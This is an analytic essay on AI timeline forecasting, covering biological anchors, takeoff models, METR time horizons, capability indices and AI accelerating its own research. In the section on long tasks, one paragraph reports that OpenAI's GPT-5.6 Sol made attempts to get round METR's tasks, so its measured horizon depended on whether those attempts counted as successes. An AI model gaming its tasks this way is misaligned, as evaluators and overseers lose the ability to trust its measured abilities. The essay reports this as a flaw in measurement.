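The upper limit holds only if the crude route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and wrongly suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond the original's level. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced them. This makes the upper limit more credible, but developers have also added techniques that Cotra didn't model, and continued improvement doesn't prove that the route leads to AGI.

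Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that people always predict powerful AI will arrive in 30 years. Cotra's 2020 report predicted exactly that. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely. He added that if such AI does arrive around the middle of the century, people who have spent the last few decades predicting it was "a few decades" away have been about right.

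The weights can also be criticized as simply Cotra's judgment. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his *Thoughts on Biological Anchors* mainly criticizes its "ecumenical" approach, which spreads belief over rival anchors. But the median depends less on the exact weights than one might expect. When the weights are added in order of compute required, starting with the lowest, the total passes 50% among the networks trained on medium tasks. Moving 20 percentage points from long tasks to short ones would lower the median requirement to around 10³³, which would bring the median date forward by only about three years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold annually. Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping every anchor except a brain-like network trained on tasks of hours to days hardly changes the result.

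A stable average can still be wrong if all the anchors share an error. Cotra judged the machine learning of 2020 to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* objects that such comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra counted all later improvements in algorithms from that year, so if her starting point described a different level of technology, every date would move.

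*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) says that the hard part is estimating the requirement, and notes that Kokotajlo, who admired the framework, replaced the anchors with his own estimates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Model, which builds on this line of work, bases its requirement on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.

### From one threshold to a changing economy

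In Cotra's model, AI has its effect all at once, when effective compute crosses a threshold. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) makes the change gradual. AI can do 20% of cognitive work at one level of effective compute and 100% at a higher level, and it takes over tasks progressively between the two. As AI does more, companies earn more from it and invest more in chips and research, and AI does a growing share of the research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents the result as a combination of Cotra's framework with economists' models of automation.

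The slope matters because automation has little effect at first and a great deal later. Suppose a research project has 100 equally long tasks, all required. If AI does 20 of them almost instantly, people finish the other 80 in four-fifths of the time, so the project goes 1.25 times as fast. If AI does 50, the speed doubles, and if it does 90, the speed rises tenfold. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do them all. He predicted that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

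Davidson's model first gave a date of around 2040 for AI able to automate the whole economy. But he took his estimate of the computing power needed for AGI mainly from Cotra. The feedback loops in his model shorten the time it takes to reach that amount, but they provide no new evidence of how much is needed.

In Davidson's model, the user chooses how quickly investment grows before and after society notices what AI can do. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) makes investment depend on returns instead. People in the model divide the economy's output between consumption now and investment in chips, research and other capital. They invest more in AI when they expect it to automate valuable work, but expanding fast is costly, so they can't build everything at once.

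Unlike a trend line, GATE can therefore be used to estimate whether continued spending would be profitable. Large investments make sense long before AGI if partial automation is profitable, but if the gains disappoint, investment falls and AGI comes later. The model assumes that people choose the best plan for the whole future, but real investors don't know how much computing power AGI needs or whether their money will produce it.

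### The growth rate that Cotra underestimated

Cotra's largest identifiable mistake was about the growth of effective compute, although critics concentrated on her anchors. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions, which were close to Cotra's, with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020 (summarised in Astral Codex Ten). Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because each year developers used about 3.6 times as much computing power and made it three times as efficient. The two forecasters were nearly right about spending and prices, but they had expected algorithms to improve by only 30% a year.

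Cotra acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on one paper, which found that between 2012 and 2019 researchers reduced the computing needed for a standard image-recognition result 44-fold, halving it about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because it would have to combine many abilities and nobody could optimise for it directly. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks at the frontier than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious savings.

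GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, so a requirement of 10³⁵ was a trillion times as many. Training compute would take almost 22 years to grow that much if it increased 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 if it increased 10.7-fold, so a forecaster could have guessed the requirement correctly and still been wrong about the date by a decade.

With the newer data, Davidson's model gives full automation by 2030, according to Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). This is partly because of faster growth and partly because Crox judged that AI could already automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, and concluded that AGI needs less computing than Davidson had assumed. That judgment is a rough estimate from surveys and a benchmark, so the 2030 date is less well supported than the measured growth rates might suggest.

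### How long can the supply keep growing?

Developers have increased the computation used in their largest training runs by spending more, buying cheaper computing and training for longer. They can't keep extending the runs, because after a year or so a rival who started later with better chips and algorithms could overtake them.

Money runs out more slowly. Cotra limits spending on a single training run to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which is about $300 billion for the United States. A developer that spent $1 billion on a run this year and multiplied that amount by 2.5 each year would reach the limit in a little over six years. Anthropic has already committed more than $300 billion to computing, but that total covers several years and all its uses of computers. Spending could keep growing at this pace well into the 2030s only if AI enlarged the economy that pays for it.

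Electricity and chip production may limit growth sooner. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Starting from 10²⁷ at the end of 2026, as in the invented example above, growth at the recent pace of 3.6-fold a year would reach 1.7 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, close to that limit.

Training data has turned out to be a less rigid limit than some people feared. Cotra's median model needed about 22 trillion examples, and in 2022 a reader of Cotra's update worried that the public internet held only about 3.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of usable text. Two years later, Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public text, which developers might exhaust between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also train models on video, sound and problems with checkable answers.

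That last method, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for reaching correct answers and has driven much of the recent progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that OpenAI expected more from extra reinforcement learning than from extra training on text. In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the cheapest gains from reinforcement learning had already been made. Developers had increased the computing used for it about a millionfold, but they started from so little that total training costs had at most doubled. Reinforcement learning then made up a large share of those costs, so another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost. Ord calculated that this would take about five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for a gain in ability no larger than the previous increase had brought.

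Ord's arithmetic is a strong argument that hardware alone can't repeat the increase, but better algorithms could provide part of it. If effective compute for reinforcement learning grew 10.7-fold a year, it would rise a millionfold in just under six years, with hardware contributing a factor of about 1,750 and algorithms about 600. Nobody has shown that the efficiency of reinforcement learning will improve that steadily, and even a 1,750-fold increase in hardware would exceed Epoch AI's limit for 2030. Developers also have other options, such as giving a model more time to work on each problem. So far the predicted slowdown isn't visible in the results, since by Amodei's account progress became much faster in the summer of 2026, after Ord made his argument.

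### If growth slows around 2030

A forecaster who expects these limits to take effect around 2030 should expect the yearly chance of AGI to fall afterwards. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers quickly test one level after another that might be enough for AGI. Once growth slows, they take longer to reach each new level.

The table shows when effective compute, starting from 10²³ operations at the end of 2020, would reach the central estimate for each of Cotra's anchors. In the last column, growth slows after 2030 to an invented rate of twofold a year.

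| Anchor | Growth stays at 10.7-fold | Growth drops to twofold after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2025 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short tasks | 2029 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2030 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 2032 | 2034 |
| Neural network, long tasks | 2034 | 2043 |
| Evolution | 2038 | 2056 |

The lifetime anchor was apparently too low, since effective compute has already passed it and the world economy isn't growing ten times faster. With steady growth, developers would reach the level for long tasks only two years after the level for medium tasks. With the slowdown, the gap is nine years, which spreads the 20% weight on long tasks out to about two percentage points a year.

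Cotra's 2022 forecast has the same shape. She put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, which means almost 4 percentage points a year just before 2040 and only 1 point a year after it. She explained that the spending boom couldn't last if it didn't lead to transformative AI. Readers objected that this required great confidence about when the boom would end. On her figures, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040, it has only a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade. The same caution applies to 2030. If the slowdown might begin in 2028 or in 2035, the yearly chance should decline gradually, not suddenly.

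Slower growth in hardware could also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need computers for their experiments. But Redwood Research expected the growth of computing to start slowing around 2029, about when AI might begin to speed up AI research substantially. The two effects could partly cancel out.

All these calculations leave out a deliberate halt to AI development. Cotra said she had not modelled outside events that might stop normal progress. A reader of her 2022 update pointed out that her emphasis on computing power makes such an event easier to imagine, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and governments can easily control them. A regulation that delayed AI by 20 years would move the date twice as far as Cotra's revision from 2050 to 2040.

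## How is a date read off the trend in what AI can do?

A forecaster who starts from computing power has to guess how much ability a given amount of it will produce. The alternative is to measure ability directly, draw a line through past results and extend it. Most tests provide only a short trend, because models go from failing to near-perfect scores within a few years, and the harder test that replaces the old one has a different scale. The testing organisation METR proposed rating tasks by how long they take a person, a scale that can cover both easy and hard tests.

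### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

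The researchers then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded at it. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks.

Next, they ran each AI model about eight times on every task and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers summarised this decline by fitting a logistic curve to each model's results:

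p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h/4^(1/β). With β at 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, a typical ratio for the models in the study.

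Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The 50% horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. The line implies that the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person would.

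### A faster trend since 2024

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurement, with 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the recent trend became steeper:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

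The original tasks already showed an acceleration, but changing the tasks shortened the recent doubling times by a further fifth. The new set made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Later models kept up the faster pace. On version 1.1, o3 had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, which is three doublings. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. When METR added the model to its page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

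METR therefore needed harder tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

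### From sixteen hours to a year

If a horizon of *h* doubles every *d* months, it reaches a target *H* after

d × log₂(H/h)

months. A working month is about 167 hours, since people don't work around the clock, and 167/16 is about 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 7 doublings away. Counting from Mythos Preview in April 2026, the dates are:

| Target | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
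|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| Working year, 50% success | 7.0 | 28 months (summer 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |
| Working month, 80% success | 5.8 | 23 months (spring 2028) | 40 months (summer 2029) |
| Working year, 80% success | 9.3 | 37 months (spring 2029) | 65 months (autumn 2031) |

If the horizon is instead a 40-hour week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a month around the middle of 2027, about the same as in the first row. The agreement is only rough support, because METR measured the two starting points with different tasks.

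Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation in 2025 and expected a one-month horizon around mid-2029, or in 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. They chose a month partly because new employees start being useful after about that long. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn a project as a new employee does, though their tasks don't test this.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

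METR's tasks are mostly about software, so forecasters look for a broader measure to check the trend against. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks on one scale. It works somewhat like METR's curve, but uses no human times. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

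Epoch AI chooses the values that best reproduce models' actual scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, because a benchmark shared by several models links their scores to the rest. When models master one benchmark, a new one can replace it on the same scale.

According to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a January 2026 essay, the index began to rise roughly twice as fast in early 2024. METR's trend steepened at about the same time, so the acceleration is probably not just a quirk of METR's tasks. But the two measures are not independent, because both test the same companies' models and rely mainly on problems with checkable answers, which are the easiest kind to train for.

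*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by Naam, reports that five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon in the models METR had tested. At that rate, an index rising 15 points a year would imply three doublings a year, or one every four months. Forecasters use this rule to estimate horizons for models METR hasn't tested, but in doing so they assume that the relation still holds for models far stronger than those it was based on.

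The index also has no score defined as AGI. Scores show which of two models is stronger, but not what either could do in a job. A time horizon at least has a unit people understand, which is why most forecasts use it.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score them. Most work is messier. The goal may change halfway, other people are involved, and nobody can say for certain whether the result is good. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 measurable kinds of messiness. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their performance improved about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half.

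Horizons also vary widely between fields. In a note for METR (January 2026), Thomas Kwa, the original study's lead author, writes that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. These figures come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which had less detailed data for many fields than the original study. Kwa estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

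Even within software, the number of hours a task takes depends on how well the person knows the code. METR timed people who were new to it. When METR gave contractors some of its own software problems, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If that ratio holds in general, a task that takes METR's testers 16 hours would take an experienced insider about one to three hours.

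Code that passes a test may also be unusable. METR's *Notes* summarise an experiment in which software project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests and would have rejected about half of them.

AI companies have begun to publish success rates for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on such work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long.

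Some of this gap is expected. If the companies' time estimates refer to people who know the code, that alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. The gap also looks smaller at 50% success. The 50% horizon is between two and three hours on OpenAI's figures, about a fifteenth of the working week in METR's update for GPT-6 Astra.

For forecasting, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings, so it would delay every date in the table above by 21 months at the faster pace and 37 at the slower. But if the horizon on real work doubles every seven months while the benchmark horizon doubles every four, the gap doubles about every nine months, and dates based on the benchmark become a steadily worse guide to when AI can do real work.

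Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Progress was faster at lower success rates. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. By October they completed more than 23% of the longer tasks, so the task length they could handle at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Agents are thus improving quickly at real work too, but they seem to be gaining the ability to do difficult tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones.

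METR found a similar weakness in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to these tasks because a program can't check the answers. Anyone who forecasts AGI from the software trend has to assume either that skill at checkable tasks will carry over to these or that developers will find another way to train for them.

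### Few long tasks, and a score that depends on the rules

To locate the point where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay critical of the method, points out that the best models' horizons rose from one hour to four in 2025, a range with only 14 tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human completion times for only five of them. Kwa relays a colleague's warning that if the estimated times for the rest are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

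The results for the strongest models are correspondingly imprecise. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes that METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curve had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

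Cheating causes larger problems. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts to get round the task counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The difference is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the four-month pace.

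More long tasks would help, but people have to do them first to show how long they take. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* writes that the existing human times, which are still incomplete, took several researcher-years to collect. Adding one point to the chart by timing ten people on a month-long task would take ten months of paid labour in total.

### Success half the time

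In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart based on a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with current AI. An accountant, for example, has to be right far more than half the time.

The 50% figure is an average across tasks, and a model may do some of them reliably and others not at all. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks a model does reliably can therefore get dependable work from one with a 50% horizon of two hours. Requiring 80% success changes the dates less than one might expect, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. In the table, it delays a one-month horizon by 9 months at the faster pace.

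Much higher standards are another matter. Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025): an agent has a constant chance of going fatally wrong in each minute of a task, as measured in human time. Its success rate then halves with every additional horizon, like the radioactivity of a decaying sample:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

For a horizon of 16 hours, this gives 99% success only on tasks shorter than about 14 minutes. METR's logistic curve, with β at 0.86, gives about 5 minutes. Both figures are calculated, not measured. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to fail the 99% standard.

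Reliability matters most where mistakes do serious damage or are hard to notice. A programmer can test code and try again if it fails, which a surgeon can't do with an operation. Time horizons are therefore a better guide to when AI could do most programming than to when it could do most jobs.

### Why forecasters still use it

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks that because of these faults we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He criticises METR for using unrealistic tasks and for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people, many of them its own professional contacts.

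Kwa agrees with much of the criticism. He says he has no idea whether the "true" horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR estimated at just under five hours, was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But he argues that the study was meant to measure the rate of improvement, and that errors in individual results do not undermine that measurement. The tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as they should have been, every horizon would be twice as long and the doubling time would stay the same. An error changes the doubling time only if it differs between long and short tasks, or between old and new models.

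That answers Witkin's point about the sample well, but it is a weaker answer to the shortage of long tasks, because the errors from that shortage mainly affect new models. It justifies more confidence in the seven-month trend since 2019 than in any precise figure for the past year.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and *METR Time Horizons* gives it similar praise. Both are comparing it with other benchmarks, most of which also have tidy tasks and automatic scoring, cover a few years at most and don't relate their scores to human work.

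### Which horizon would count as AGI?

Nobody has established that AGI corresponds to a horizon of a month, a year or any other length. When the original study appeared, many readers took it as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* replied that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the earliest forecasts.

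Longer horizons are also harder to interpret. People who spend three years on a project consult colleagues, get feedback from a manager and change their plans. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace such a person if given the same feedback, or could do the whole project alone. METR's original tasks involve no conversation with a human, so results on them can't answer this question. He also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over, since an AI that needs help half as often may need more help each time.

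One argument says that no finite horizon is enough. An AGI could do whatever people can do, however long it takes them, so its horizon would be infinite. An ordinary exponential never reaches infinity, so if AGI does arrive, each doubling must eventually take less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months and each one after it is 10% shorter. The time for all of them, without end, is

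4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

From April 2026, that gives an infinite horizon in August 2029. If each doubling is only 5% shorter than the last, the total is 80 months and the date is the end of 2032. At 2%, it is 200 months, or the end of 2042. The measurements are far too noisy to tell 2% from 10%. Kwa reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing this assumption alone can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

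Forecasts of when AI will reach a finite horizon are much less sensitive to changes in the doubling time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches a one-year horizon after 21 months instead of 28, and if each takes 10% more, it does so after 38. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide to when AI will manage certain long software tasks, but a date for AGI depends mostly on an assumption that can't be tested against the trend.

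### Whether the trend will bend

METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. It saw no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. Progress then outpaced the long-run trend. Planned Obsolescence calculated that the trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview was already close to that in April.

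*METR Time Horizons* expected a slowdown because, as Ord had also argued, the easy gains from reinforcement learning couldn't last. Its best guess was that doubling times would begin to lengthen in 2026 and return to seven months in 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no sign of this yet. Even if the slowdown comes, progress already made won't be lost. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven leaves horizons about ten times longer than they would have been, which is about two years' growth at the old rate.

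The trend could also steepen if AI takes over part of the work of improving AI. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR has looked for this inside Anthropic, and that its best guess is that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. A straight line on METR's chart accounts for this feedback only to the extent that it has already affected the models plotted there.

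## Is AI speeding up its own development, and what does that do to the forecasts?

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that could design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. But while each improvement in AI helps researchers find the next one, the next one is usually harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

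### What makes the feedback grow or fade

In the simplest model of this feedback, AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the research done each year grows in proportion to the software's efficiency. Suppose that whenever the total of all research ever done doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

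2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and progress is exponential. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, and all future doublings together take less than three and a half times as long as the next one. Forecasters call this runaway case a software-only singularity, because it needs no new chips. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The AI researchers keep getting better, but the problems get harder faster.

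It's difficult to estimate *r* from the past, because companies hired more researchers, bought more chips and found better ideas all at once.

The simple model also leaves out experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas about training, and thinking faster doesn't free up chips any sooner. An AI with good "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running, can learn more from the same computing power, but it still has to run experiments.

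People may also continue to do some of the tasks. Their share of the work limits the overall speed, as in Davidson's model, so the feedback can be weak for years and then strengthen quickly as AI takes over the last few tasks.

### Three ways of dating an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project built its AI Futures Model to put dates on this process. The model simulates how far AI takes over coding and how good its research taste becomes, then feeds the resulting speed-up back into AI progress. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compares the forecasters' three ways of estimating how capable that AI must be.

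They began with METR's time horizons, but people disagree about which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would.

Another method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to check, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

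The forecasters prefer to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the part that AI adds is uplift minus 1. The simplest version assumes that this part grows exponentially. If uplift is *u* today, the Automated Coder requires *U*, and uplift minus 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present coding uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20x. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each:

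| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Threshold | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | early 2030 |

The 32x is the median threshold in the full model. It makes little difference, but a slower doubling time makes a lot.

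Kokotajlo's doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. The last survey followed the arrival of Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's earlier trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. He chose five months because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still right if staff always exaggerate what AI adds by the same proportion, but it is too short if their exaggeration has grown.

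Kokotajlo found it striking that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing them.

Each of them then adjusted the model's output by judgment. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, were:

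| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three used the same model, and their dates for a 10% chance are within five months of each other, but their dates for a 90% chance differ by 40 years. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

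### How much faster does AI make people?

The uplift method depends on an accurate estimate of present uplift. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI but believed it had made them faster. People can therefore misjudge whether AI helps them, as well as how much.

METR's follow-up trial found a speedup of between 1.04x and 1.2x. But in February METR (2026) called this result unreliable, mainly because many developers now refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI. Those who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse, so the estimate is probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that AI probably sped up developers more in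 early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

With trials harder to run, forecasters have had to rely more on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speed-up of 3x but an increase of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. The difference makes sense if AI lets people do many tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

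Respondents put the change in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. These answers are only a rough check on Kokotajlo's doubling time, because they measure value rather than coding speed. From 2025 to 2026, the gain from AI (the amount above 1x) doubled about every seven months, which in the simple model would put the Automated Coder in January 2029. Under the respondents' forecast for 2027, the gain would double about every 20 months, which would move the date to late 2033.

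Researchers reported larger gains in Anthropic's internal surveys. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that they put their gain from Claude Opus 4.6 at 2x in February, and their gain from Mythos Preview at 4x on average. He accepts that progress was rapid but doubts the absolute size of the reported gains. In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and judged that it provided little evidence about the level of risk.

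Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal 4x would mean Anthropic gains as much from its AI as it would from having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. The writer thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer at Anthropic contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, researchers' uplift from coding agents alone is above 2x in every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His assumption about quality is doubtful, because software maintainers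 would have rejected much of the AI-written code in METR's earlier experiment.

### Why faster researchers don't bring equally fast progress

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the figure they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if the newer figure is accurate, nobody should expect Anthropic's models to improve 12 times as fast.

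One reason is waiting. Suppose a project used to consist of 60% work at a desk and 40% waiting for training runs. If AI makes the desk work 12 times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/12) ≈ 2.2

Even infinitely fast desk work would raise this only to 2.5.

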